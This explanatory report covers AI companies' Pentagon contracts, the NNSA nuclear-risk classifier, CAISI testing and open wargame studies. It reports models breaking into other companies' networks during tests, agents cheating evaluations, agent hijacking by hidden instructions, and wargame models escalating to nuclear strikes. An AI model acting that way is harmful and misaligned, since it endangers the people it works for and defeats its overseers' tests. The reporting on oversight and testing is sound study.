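All four companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Each agreement also has an "information sharing" provision, under which the Pentagon may give the developer benchmark datasets (collections of test tasks) for military uses, briefings on missions and threats, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the developer briefs the Pentagon on how well its models perform, how people use them and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon on the "AI tactics and techniques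 of adversaries", which is close to the work of an intelligence agency. Some of these briefings would be classified.

Military benchmark data should help developers make better models, because a company that has never seen a military maintenance log can only guess what a mechanic needs from one. But a developer that has the test tasks can also train on them, which would make them an unreliable measure of the model. The Pentagon could avoid this by withholding some tasks for a final test, but Biddle mentions no clause that requires it to do so.

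According to the contracts, the mission briefings should inform the "development / release of technologies". A company might therefore delay or change a commercial product because of something its staff heard in a classified briefing, and its other customers would not know why.

The exchange also has commercial value. The companies agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's strategy for adopting AI, so they advise their customer on how to use more of what they sell and may learn its plans before competitors do. Large buyers often consult suppliers, and the Pentagon could hardly plan for the most capable models without talking to their developers. But it would also need advice from experts with nothing to sell, which these contracts cannot provide.

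Engineers and policy experts from all four companies agreed to join tabletop exercises, in which participants decide what they would do at each stage of a simulated crisis. Google was to lead several seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon hoped this contact would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI and military conflict, told Biddle that engineers were "working in lockstep" with the Pentagon on surveillance, targeting and killing. She thinks the contracts cast doubt on the limits that companies say they have placed on military use, because Anthropic and OpenAI claimed firm red lines on autonomous weapons long after agreeing to work on "autonomous systems". The contracts support her point about close cooperation, but her inference about weapons is less certain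 because "autonomous systems" could also include supply drones or software that defends a network.

### Forecasting risks for a customer

The companies also agreed to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises". Threat ideation means thinking up ways a system could fail or someone could misuse it. Part of this was already public. Calibre Defence's *Defence AI Anthropic awarded DoD agreement for frontier AI* says that Anthropic would use its forecasting skills to help defence experts anticipate hostile uses of AI. The released papers add the Pentagon's reasons for wanting the forecasts.

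According to the contracts, AI companies have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and a clear view of the next wave of technology. The Pentagon wants to understand the risks of models that are close to release so it can reduce them and "avoid strategic surprise". This makes sense, because a developer sees its next model months before anyone else, while an outside expert has to extrapolate from the current one. If early tests suggested the next model would be far better at finding flaws in software, the company could warn the Pentagon, which could start repairing its networks before the release.

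Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubts that the companies deserve this confidence. She told Biddle that their forecasts so far have contained little evidence and emphasised risks that benefit the companies, such as a supposed AI arms race. She also questioned whether the companies are fit to help build safeguards, since OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Her broadest objection is to self-reporting, which she considers a conflict of interest. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when companies take over decisions about risks to people's lives.

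*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) presents Khlaaf's argument more fully. It starts from risk thresholds, the levels of risk that a society is willing to bear. Analysts of nuclear systems established such thresholds during the Cold War, and engineers still evaluate defence systems against them. Governments have not agreed on any for AI. Khlaaf argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations have set their own risk tolerances instead, and that talk of an arms race and human extinction has skewed them.

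A company may be the best source for an estimate that its next model has, say, a one in fifty chance of leaking secret data in a year of use, but it has no special authority to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In the wording that Biddle quotes, the companies only inform the Pentagon, which still makes the decision. Khlaaf's democratic objection is therefore strongest if officials adopt a company's forecast because they don't know enough to question it. This is a realistic worry, since some officials have admitted that they don't understand basic AI concepts.

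The break-ins are good evidence for her doubts about competence, because the companies failed to keep their models out of other companies' networks during tests. The break-ins are weaker evidence that companies hide bad news, since OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them.

Bias is a harder problem. Competition between the four companies should help a little, because Google has no reason to play down a danger in OpenAI's models. But all four benefit if the Pentagon believes that AI is about to transform war, so comparing their forecasts would not expose a shared exaggeration. Scoring the companies' forecasts would help more. The Pentagon could record each forecast with a date and a probability, check it once the model is in use, and learn over several years which companies to believe. It could publish the scores while keeping the forecasts secret.

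Khlaaf would prefer independent assessment, but assessors would need early access to unreleased models, which only the companies can give. She told DefenseScoop, in remarks that also appear in AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the four contracts seemed to allow. She added that the Pentagon had recently reduced its own capacity for testing by halving the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

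### OpenAI's amendment and its public account

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI signed an amendment that extended its agreement to classified networks. Anthropic had refused to sign an equivalent amendment. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the deal "definitely rushed".

Under a new clause, OpenAI embeds engineers with the military to help government staff set up and use the system. The engineers "can be deployed to warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run military operations in a region such as the Middle East or a field such as cyberspace. The amendment also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full.

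OpenAI published its own description, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the next day and added to it on 2 March. It lists three red lines: no use of the model for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI writes that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the safeguards it runs with the model. These include classifiers, programs that can flag or block certain requests. OpenAI says they will let it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines. It provides the model only through the cloud, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay "in the loop". The description quotes several clauses of the contract but does not include the full text.

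OpenAI presents its engineers partly as a safeguard, whereas the released clause is about helping the military use the system. One person can do both jobs, and an engineer in a command headquarters might notice a misuse that a classifier would miss. But an engineer will find it difficult to object to the work of a unit they are there to help, particularly without the authority to stop it or a manager elsewhere to call. The "System Oversight" section may deal with this, but its heading doesn't show who oversees whom. It could also cover how the Pentagon supervises the system, or limits on what OpenAI's staff may see.

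The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy is the directive that calls for "appropriate" human judgement, and the Pentagon can rewrite that directive. OpenAI answers that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published clauses only partly support this. A sentence about testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the phrase about human control has no date.

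OpenAI also argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model to run on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only contract doesn't permit. This is convincing for a drone that has to keep working after an enemy jams its radio link. But a weapon with a good connection could in principle take instructions from a model in a data centre, so the restriction makes it harder to use the model in autonomous weapons but doesn't rule it out.

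The terms on surveillance changed within days. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. The language OpenAI announced on 2 March rules out deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sources. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned about commercial data and dismissed OpenAI's contract in a leaked memo as "80% safety theater". Amodei runs a competitor, so his verdict should be discounted somewhat, but the new wording addresses the loophole he described. It still covers only "deliberate" and "intentional" surveillance, which may allow the collection of Americans' data during a search for someone else. The released amendment predates these additions.

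OpenAI also said the Pentagon had assured it that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) would not use its services under the agreement. Altman wrote that any such use would require "a follow-on modification", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The assurance does not appear in the contract language that OpenAI quoted. Poulson found that OpenAI also had a separate $3.5 million contract to provide "AI platform training" to US Cyber Command, whose commander has also served as director of the NSA. This doesn't contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a military command and not an intelligence agency, but it means that the 2025 agreements and their amendments don't cover all of OpenAI's military work. The official database shows the Cyber Command contract only to people who log in.

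OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. To do so, it would have to discover the breach and be willing to give up a major customer. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in July OpenAI repeated the three red lines as terms of its Pentagon contracts. This restatement left out the qualifying phrases in the clauses OpenAI had published.

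None of the released Google or xAI papers has an oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, because the government has not produced their contracts for classified networks. At least one supplier other than OpenAI may have negotiated something similar. Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The article doesn't identify the company. OpenAI told reporters that its entry in the May announcement was the agreement it had made public in March.

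### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The release also started an argument about whether OpenAI had agreed to supply a model that rarely refuses military requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of the contract labelled P00003. This version required OpenAI to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". In a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February, OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003.

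The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts and told it to leave out drafts. The document was not marked as a draft. When The Intercept asked whether it was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

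OpenAI denies that it accepted the wording. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document seemed to be an earlier draft, and that the Pentagon had removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, also suggested it might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying.

Days later, the government's lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the Pentagon would send the correct one, but gave no date. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase was not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* gave the same conflicting accounts in mid-September, when OpenAI had still not published the full contract. The correct version does not seem to have become public since.

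A mix-up is plausible because officials had hundreds of pages to sort and could easily have matched the signatures, which are on a separate document, with the wrong text. But Pentagon staff selected and cleared the document for a request that excluded drafts, and a lawyer then vouched for it when asked directly. The Pentagon's later statement doesn't settle the matter, because it covers only "active" contracts. OpenAI signed a newer version on 27 February, so the phrase could have been in force for three weeks and still be absent from every active contract. Evans's denial is broader and would be false in that case.

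In either case, the Pentagon wanted the phrase, since Evans himself attributes the draft to the Pentagon. This fits Hegseth's order, issued four weeks before the February signing, to use models free of restrictive usage policies.

It is less clear what the phrase would have required. Khlaaf thinks it probably meant "little or no safeguards". But military customers also make legitimate requests that a public chatbot should refuse. A bomb-disposal team, for example, may need to know exactly how a device works.

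The clause also didn't specify which requests to count when calculating the refusal rate. Suppose soldiers make 1,000 requests and 10 are unlawful. A model that refuses only those 10 has a refusal rate of 1%, and a model with no safeguards has a rate of 0%. Someone could reasonably call either rate minimal. The contract mentions "national security problem sets" for testing the models, but the paperwork doesn't describe them, so the public cannot tell which requests the Pentagon had in mind.

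A low refusal rate could be compatible with OpenAI's promise not to supply "guardrails off" models, because a classifier can block a request that the model itself would answer. The 27 February amendment has the same heading about testing mission models, but the government redacted all the text under it. Readers can't check whether the amendment dropped the phrase or what replaced it.

### What a redacted contract can prove

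The released contracts are good evidence of what the two sides wanted and allowed. They establish that the Pentagon sought risk forecasts from the companies whose models it was buying, and that OpenAI's engineers are allowed to work in command headquarters. They are much weaker evidence of what happened next. The phrase "can be deployed" allows OpenAI to send engineers but doesn't establish that it sent any. The contracts also scheduled forecasting exercises, but the public cannot know whether the companies gave the Pentagon specific warnings or repeated what was already on their websites.

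Answering that would take records of the work itself, such as the forecasts, the dates of the exercises and the reports that officials accepted. Journalists can more easily ask for these by name now that they have seen the contracts. In Pozen's terms, the release has made some deep secrets shallower. A senator or a judge can now ask specifically about the section called "System Oversight", even though it is fully redacted.

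Redactions are easy to overinterpret. The redacted oversight section might contain weak controls that would embarrass both sides, or strong ones that OpenAI would be glad to publish if it could. As in the worked example of chosen silence, outsiders can't tell whether a company must stay quiet or prefers to. Biddle reports that the government cited corporate confidentiality as well as military secrecy to justify redacting newly added deliverables. Corporate confidentiality protects a company's market position, which is a poor reason to hide from taxpayers what they are paying for.

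Other requests have produced less information. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* describes records from the Air Force Research Laboratory, which paid a company more than $100,000 for work related to generative AI. The Air Force redacted whole pages and would not say what the company had done.

Future contracts may contain more information about the models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 gave buyers standard wording to make suppliers document their language models. The memo implements a White House policy against ideological bias in AI. Under that policy, a supplier that didn't develop the model may have to disclose any filters or instructions it has added. But the policy exempts national security systems, and only encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Suppliers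 would give this information to the Pentagon, so the public might still have to sue to see it.

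## What classified and open tests have found

The released contracts describe tests and forecasts that the companies agreed to help with, but give no results. The most detailed public account of a classified test comes from outside the Pentagon. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that maintains the country's nuclear stockpile, tested whether Claude could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The work led to a filter that Anthropic began using on its commercial service in 2025.

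### How NNSA and Anthropic built the filter

Such a test needs the classified answers, which NNSA could not give to Anthropic or type into a commercial chatbot, so its specialists tested Claude inside a classified system. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported in November 2024 that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since April, and that the pilot would run until February with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed nobody had used a leading AI model in a top-secret environment before. According to Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan*, a summary of a WIRED article, the tests ran on top-secret Amazon servers that the Energy Department already had. NNSA staff could try to get weapons knowledge out of Claude there and compare its answers with classified facts.

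After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company's team to see it. The list let engineers who lacked the specialists' secret knowledge make similar judgements about which conversations were worrying. It may have omitted the most revealing indicators, because those could themselves be too secret to share.

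Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels each conversation as concerning or benign, much as a spam filter sorts email. NNSA could not show Anthropic its classified material, and Anthropic did not want to give its users' conversations to a national security agency, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts. Anthropic used examples from NNSA to generate hundreds of prompts, some meant to be harmful and some benign, and ran them through the classifier. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

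This arrangement reduces the developer's conflict of interest, because an agency with its own expertise checked the answers. But Anthropic still generated the prompts and reported the scores. It also doesn't say whether the final scores came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the prompts as material for both training and testing. If the same prompts were used for both, the scores would be too high.

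### What the filter's scores can support

Anthropic reported that in this preliminary testing the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The company didn't publish the number of prompts of each kind, but these percentages are enough to estimate the share that were harmful.

The classifier made no errors on benign prompts, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and mislabelled 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 0.73).

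FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the only published count of prompts, "more than 300". If there were 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 were benign, so the claim of no false positives is based on roughly 81 prompts.

If the classifier's true false-positive rate were 3.6%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 81 benign prompts, since (1 − 0.036)⁸¹ ≈ 0.05. At the 95% confidence level, the result is therefore compatible with a filter that wrongly flags up to about one benign conversation in 27. The actual total number of prompts was probably slightly above 300. For example, 231 harmful prompts with 12 misses and 85 benign prompts would reproduce all three percentages, and would lower the bound only to 3.5%.

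An error rate of 3.7% may sound small, but harmful conversations are rare in real use. Imagine that the filter screens a million benign conversations and 100 concerning ones. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic hasn't published the real ones. At the published detection rate, the filter would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of false alarms depends on a rate that the test measured only loosely:

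| True false-positive rate | Chance of no errors in 81 benign prompts | False alarms per million | Share of flagged conversations that are concerning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 44% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 36,000 | 0.3% |

A perfect score on 81 prompts would be unsurprising in any of the first three rows, but the reviewers' workload would be manageable in the first and nearly impossible in the third. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts without an error. Synthetic prompts are easy to generate, but NNSA staff would have had to check many more labels.

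Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the mix of prompts. A filter that never flagged anything would have scored 27% on this test but more than 99.9% on the imaginary traffic above.

The detection rate is better supported. The test used about 231 harmful prompts, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9% for the share that the filter misses. But that range applies only to prompts like those in the test. Someone trying to avoid detection would split a question into harmless-looking pieces or disguise it as fiction, and Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many of the test prompts were written in these ways.

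### What happened after deployment

By August 2025 Anthropic had begun running the classifier on some of Claude's traffic as an experimental safeguard. The company reports that the classifier performed well and gives two examples but no rates.

The first example shows that the classifier produced false positives in real use. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, it wrongly flagged some conversations about those events. Anthropic found that a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly recognised them as discussions of current affairs. The company concedes that its synthetic prompts were clear examples of harmful or benign exchanges, while real conversations were more complex.

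In the other example, Anthropic's red-teamers sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running, and it flagged the prompts. This was a fair surprise test and is better evidence than a planned demonstration. But the testers weren't trying to get past this classifier, and Anthropic doesn't mention it catching any outside users.

The account leaves out whether Claude could have helped anyone build a weapon, which is the finding that would matter most to the public. Axios reported that Anthropic wouldn't disclose the pilot's results because they were so sensitive. The filter would make sense either as a precaution, if Claude could provide very little relevant information, or as an urgent repair, if it could provide a lot. An outsider can't tell which it was, or whether Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more dangerous than Claude 3 Sonnet. There is good reason to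 keep the details secret, but stating whether the risk had risen or fallen from one model to the next would have revealed far less.

Still, the project produced a safeguard from secret work and published some evidence about it, which few other closed evaluations have done. Anthropic said it would share the method with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement it. The partnership became uncertain after the administration told agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reports that the Energy Department says it is reviewing all its existing contracts with the company. If NNSA can no longer test Claude, the filter will keep relying on indicators that NNSA staff wrote for older models.

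### CAISI's agreements and its taskforce

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of testing on a larger scale. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026, bringing the total to five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

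Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before and after their release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* states that developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Removing the safeguards lets testers measure a model's knowledge, which is hard to do if it keeps refusing to answer. In a March presentation to an advisory committee, NIST (2026) said that developers also agree to waive any terms of service that forbid attempts to defeat the safeguards, and that the two sides agree to share results confidentially so that the developer can improve the safeguards.

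The agreements are voluntary. Nothing obliges a developer to fix what CAISI finds, or to delay a release while it does so.

CAISI draws on other agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* announced it in November 2024. Its initial members came from the Pentagon, the National Security Agency, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies. They share specialists and equipment, develop tests and carry out joint red-teaming on nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber risks. The taskforce's remit also includes "conventional military capabilities", so it is closer to the Pentagon's interests than the NNSA project was.

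One of its goals, according to the March presentation, is to send findings to the government's national security community "for use in their mission space". Agencies could use a finding defensively, for example by repairing software that a new model has learned to attack. But some member agencies carry out their own cyber operations, so they would also be interested in a test showing that a model is good at breaking into networks. The public description doesn't distinguish between the two uses.

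### How many results are public

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The announcement of this figure didn't break it down by company, subject or level of secrecy, so outsiders can't match it to published reports. NIST's March presentation lists two publications under its evaluations of Chinese models, both about DeepSeek. If each came from a separate evaluation, they would account for about a twentieth of the total. CAISI may have published others that the slides omit, but the share made public is probably small.

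The choice to evaluate DeepSeek was partly political. The White House's AI Action Plan asked NIST to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models where appropriate, while CAISI's agreements with American developers provide for confidential sharing. The public could therefore read in detail about DeepSeek's weaknesses. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* summarises CAISI's conclusion that DeepSeek underperformed in accuracy, security and cost efficiency. Such comparisons can be accurate and still mislead if the testers publish only one side's faults.

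CAISI has been more open about its methods. In January 2025 it published its first experiments on agent hijacking, in which hidden instructions in a file or message take over an AI agent, and released the improved test code. It has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. Other researchers can use this work to run their own tests, which partly makes up for not seeing CAISI's results.

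CAISI then stopped publishing its model assessments, though it went on testing models internally. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a June 2026 Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, cites people familiar with the matter who said White House officials had told CAISI to halt publication while the administration carried out a new executive order. Officials also told it to take down the May announcement of its agreements.

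The halt has lasted longer than that explanation suggested. Congress began asking about it in August. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still wasn't publishing. It also had no permanent head, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles, analyse the results and publish the data.

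The administration has withheld material about the rules for testing as well as the results. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework in August for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under FOIA for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents. By Thompson and Gutmann's test, the framework should be open even if the test prompts are not.

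### Documented fixes and the British comparison

Closed testing is easier to defend if it leads to fixes, and the public can sometimes confirm those fixes without seeing the test. NIST says its agreements drive "voluntary product improvements", but its May announcement gives no examples. Developers can describe the fixes in a system card, the report a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks.

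Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* examined two of these in July 2026, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models. Both list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's AI Security Institute, and neither lists any from CAISI. Like CAISI, the British institute depends on voluntary access, and it has no direct regulatory powers. A developer can evidently name a government tester and describe what it found without ending the cooperation.

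Transformer infers that the British institute has been better than CAISI at finding flaws. That may be right, since it has more than three times the staff. It also has almost six times the funding by Transformer's count, or about eight times by the Associated Press's. But the system cards can't confirm the inference, because CAISI might have found similar flaws and shared them confidentially, or concentrated on classified subjects that a developer could not describe.

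The British arrangement has limits too. The developer still chooses what goes into its system card and may not fix the flaws it reports there. The institute also has close ties to British intelligence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These ties don't seem to have stopped the institute from letting others publish some of its findings.

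Good testing is also of little use if nobody acts on the results. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the administration used export controls to block Mythos and Fable, but its evaluation appears to have had little influence on the decision. The public couldn't compare the decision with the evidence because it didn't have the evidence.

### Crisis simulations that anyone can read

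Researchers without clearances can give commercial models an invented crisis and publish the full results, though they can't test the models against classified answers. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran such tests in 2024, using wargames among fictional nations. Most of their models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases the games ended in nuclear use. Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a wargame between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and the models' answers shifted when the scenario changed.

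In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers in a crisis that developed over many turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. They acted simultaneously. The options ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw descriptions of them without numbers. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that model knew it was an accident.

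At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of a strategic nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession, even when it was losing. When models backed down, they only reduced the violence.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it lost all four matches against the other models and seldom used nuclear weapons. With one, it won six out of eight and crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then ordered nuclear strikes just before time ran out. It described the strikes as limited to military targets, but the accident rule turned them into full nuclear war. Payne concludes that testers should vary the time pressure, because a model that seems safe in a slow crisis may behave differently in a fast one. The same would apply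 to a classified trial.

The 95% figure for tactical nuclear use may include accidents, which occurred in 86% of the games. Payne's count of games that reached full nuclear war includes two in which an accident pushed GPT-5.2 there. Only Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once. The deadlines were also part of particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. One leader's profile stressed unpredictability, and some instructions warned that an opportunity might not come again. These details encouraged boldness, so a model that played the part well would look dangerous. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

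### Why another study found so little nuclear use

A larger study from August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict Payne's. It used 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, with different countries in the decision-maker's role, to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force. Each model chose to use nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

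Part of the gap comes from whether strikes are counted per game or per choice. Games in Payne's study averaged about 16 turns, so the two players made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, 47% of such games would include at least one. The rest probably comes from differences between the tasks. Payne's models had an opponent who might strike first, a history of threats and something to win, whereas Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation. The models also differed, although both studies used GPT-5.2.

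Nuclear threats were much more common than nuclear use. The share of answers that chose either a threat or a strike ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. It also depended on which country the model was advising, averaging 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because some countries do rely more on early nuclear threats, and the models often mentioned national policies such as China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

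Their most useful finding for a military buyer is that the models often answered the same question inconsistently. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs, but this seems to explain little of the disagreement, since the models showed only a weak preference for particular positions in the list. An officer who consulted such a model once might never learn that asking again would have produced different advice.

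However, a model can be consistent without having good judgement. Gemini gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also chose nuclear use most often. The study can't show which answers were good, because it has no correct answers or human experts to compare them with. Its multiple-choice format also leaves out options that a real adviser would suggest. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a small sample, models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and in more than half of those about arms control, where they always proposed cooperation with conditions.

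Readers can identify weaknesses in these studies because the researchers published their methods. Payne released his code and results, and Jensen and colleagues released every scenario, prompt and answer. Three of the benchmark's seven authors come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and the other four from Scale AI, a company that has built a model for the defence sector. Readers concerned about conflicts of interest can recalculate the benchmark's figures, but nobody outside the project can do the same for the NNSA filter.

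But open researchers have no special access to the developers' training data. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 was restrained because its training rewarded harmless answers, and that the deadline overcame this restraint, but he can't confirm this without information from OpenAI. Models also change quickly. By July 2026 OpenAI had moved on to GPT-5.6, so results for GPT-5.2 may not describe what its customers now use.

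### Dangerous knowledge and reliable performance

None of these tests measured how well a model does a military job. Testers looking for dangerous knowledge want to know whether a model can do something harmful at all, so they remove its safeguards and give it repeated chances. If it plans a successful break-in on one attempt in 20, they should report a dangerous ability. But a soldier using the same model to defend a network would call it useless if it failed 19 times out of 20.

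Good safety results don't carry over to military tasks either. An official who cites "classified national security testing" to defend a targeting system should therefore have to say what the testers measured. TRAINS, whose remit includes conventional military capabilities, might be able to help, but it has published no error rates for a military task.

The crisis simulations are a little more relevant to military use, since unstable advice would be a problem in many kinds of planning. Even so, the Pentagon is less likely to ask a language model whether to launch a missile than to have it summarise reports or sort images, where people can check its answers. In a proper trial, testers would run the model on many past cases with known outcomes, count its errors, and record whether the operators noticed them.

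It would also need to test the complete system. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic versions they studied, and that each such system needs independent testing. Agents are harder still to test. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that testers who check only whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way. A military agent might produce a correct supply order after copying restricted files to the wrong place, and testers would find out only if they had a record of every step.

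## What developers know about military use

If an AI agent used by the military copied restricted files to the wrong place, the record of its steps would stay on the classified network, where its developer might never see it. Developers nonetheless present themselves as a check on misuse. OpenAI says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because it would not drop two restrictions. To act as a check, a company would have to know how the military uses its model and be able to object to misuse.

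Much of the evidence on what developers can see and control once their models are running on military systems comes from Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon. To win them, the company had to give judges this information about Claude.

### What Anthropic could see

The fullest account is in Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through other companies' platforms.

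On its commercial service, Anthropic limits misuse through training, a usage policy and monitoring that sometimes intervenes when it detects harmful activity. The monitoring on Claude Gov is much weaker. It gives prompts a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic can see neither the scores nor the Pentagon's prompts. Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy, which was purely contractual, and no "direct visibility" into how the Pentagon used the model.

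Once a customer has deployed Claude on a military system, Anthropic cannot alter the model or shut it down. To change it, the company must train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud providers test before approving. The testers give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests, so it may learn only the results that the Pentagon chooses to share.

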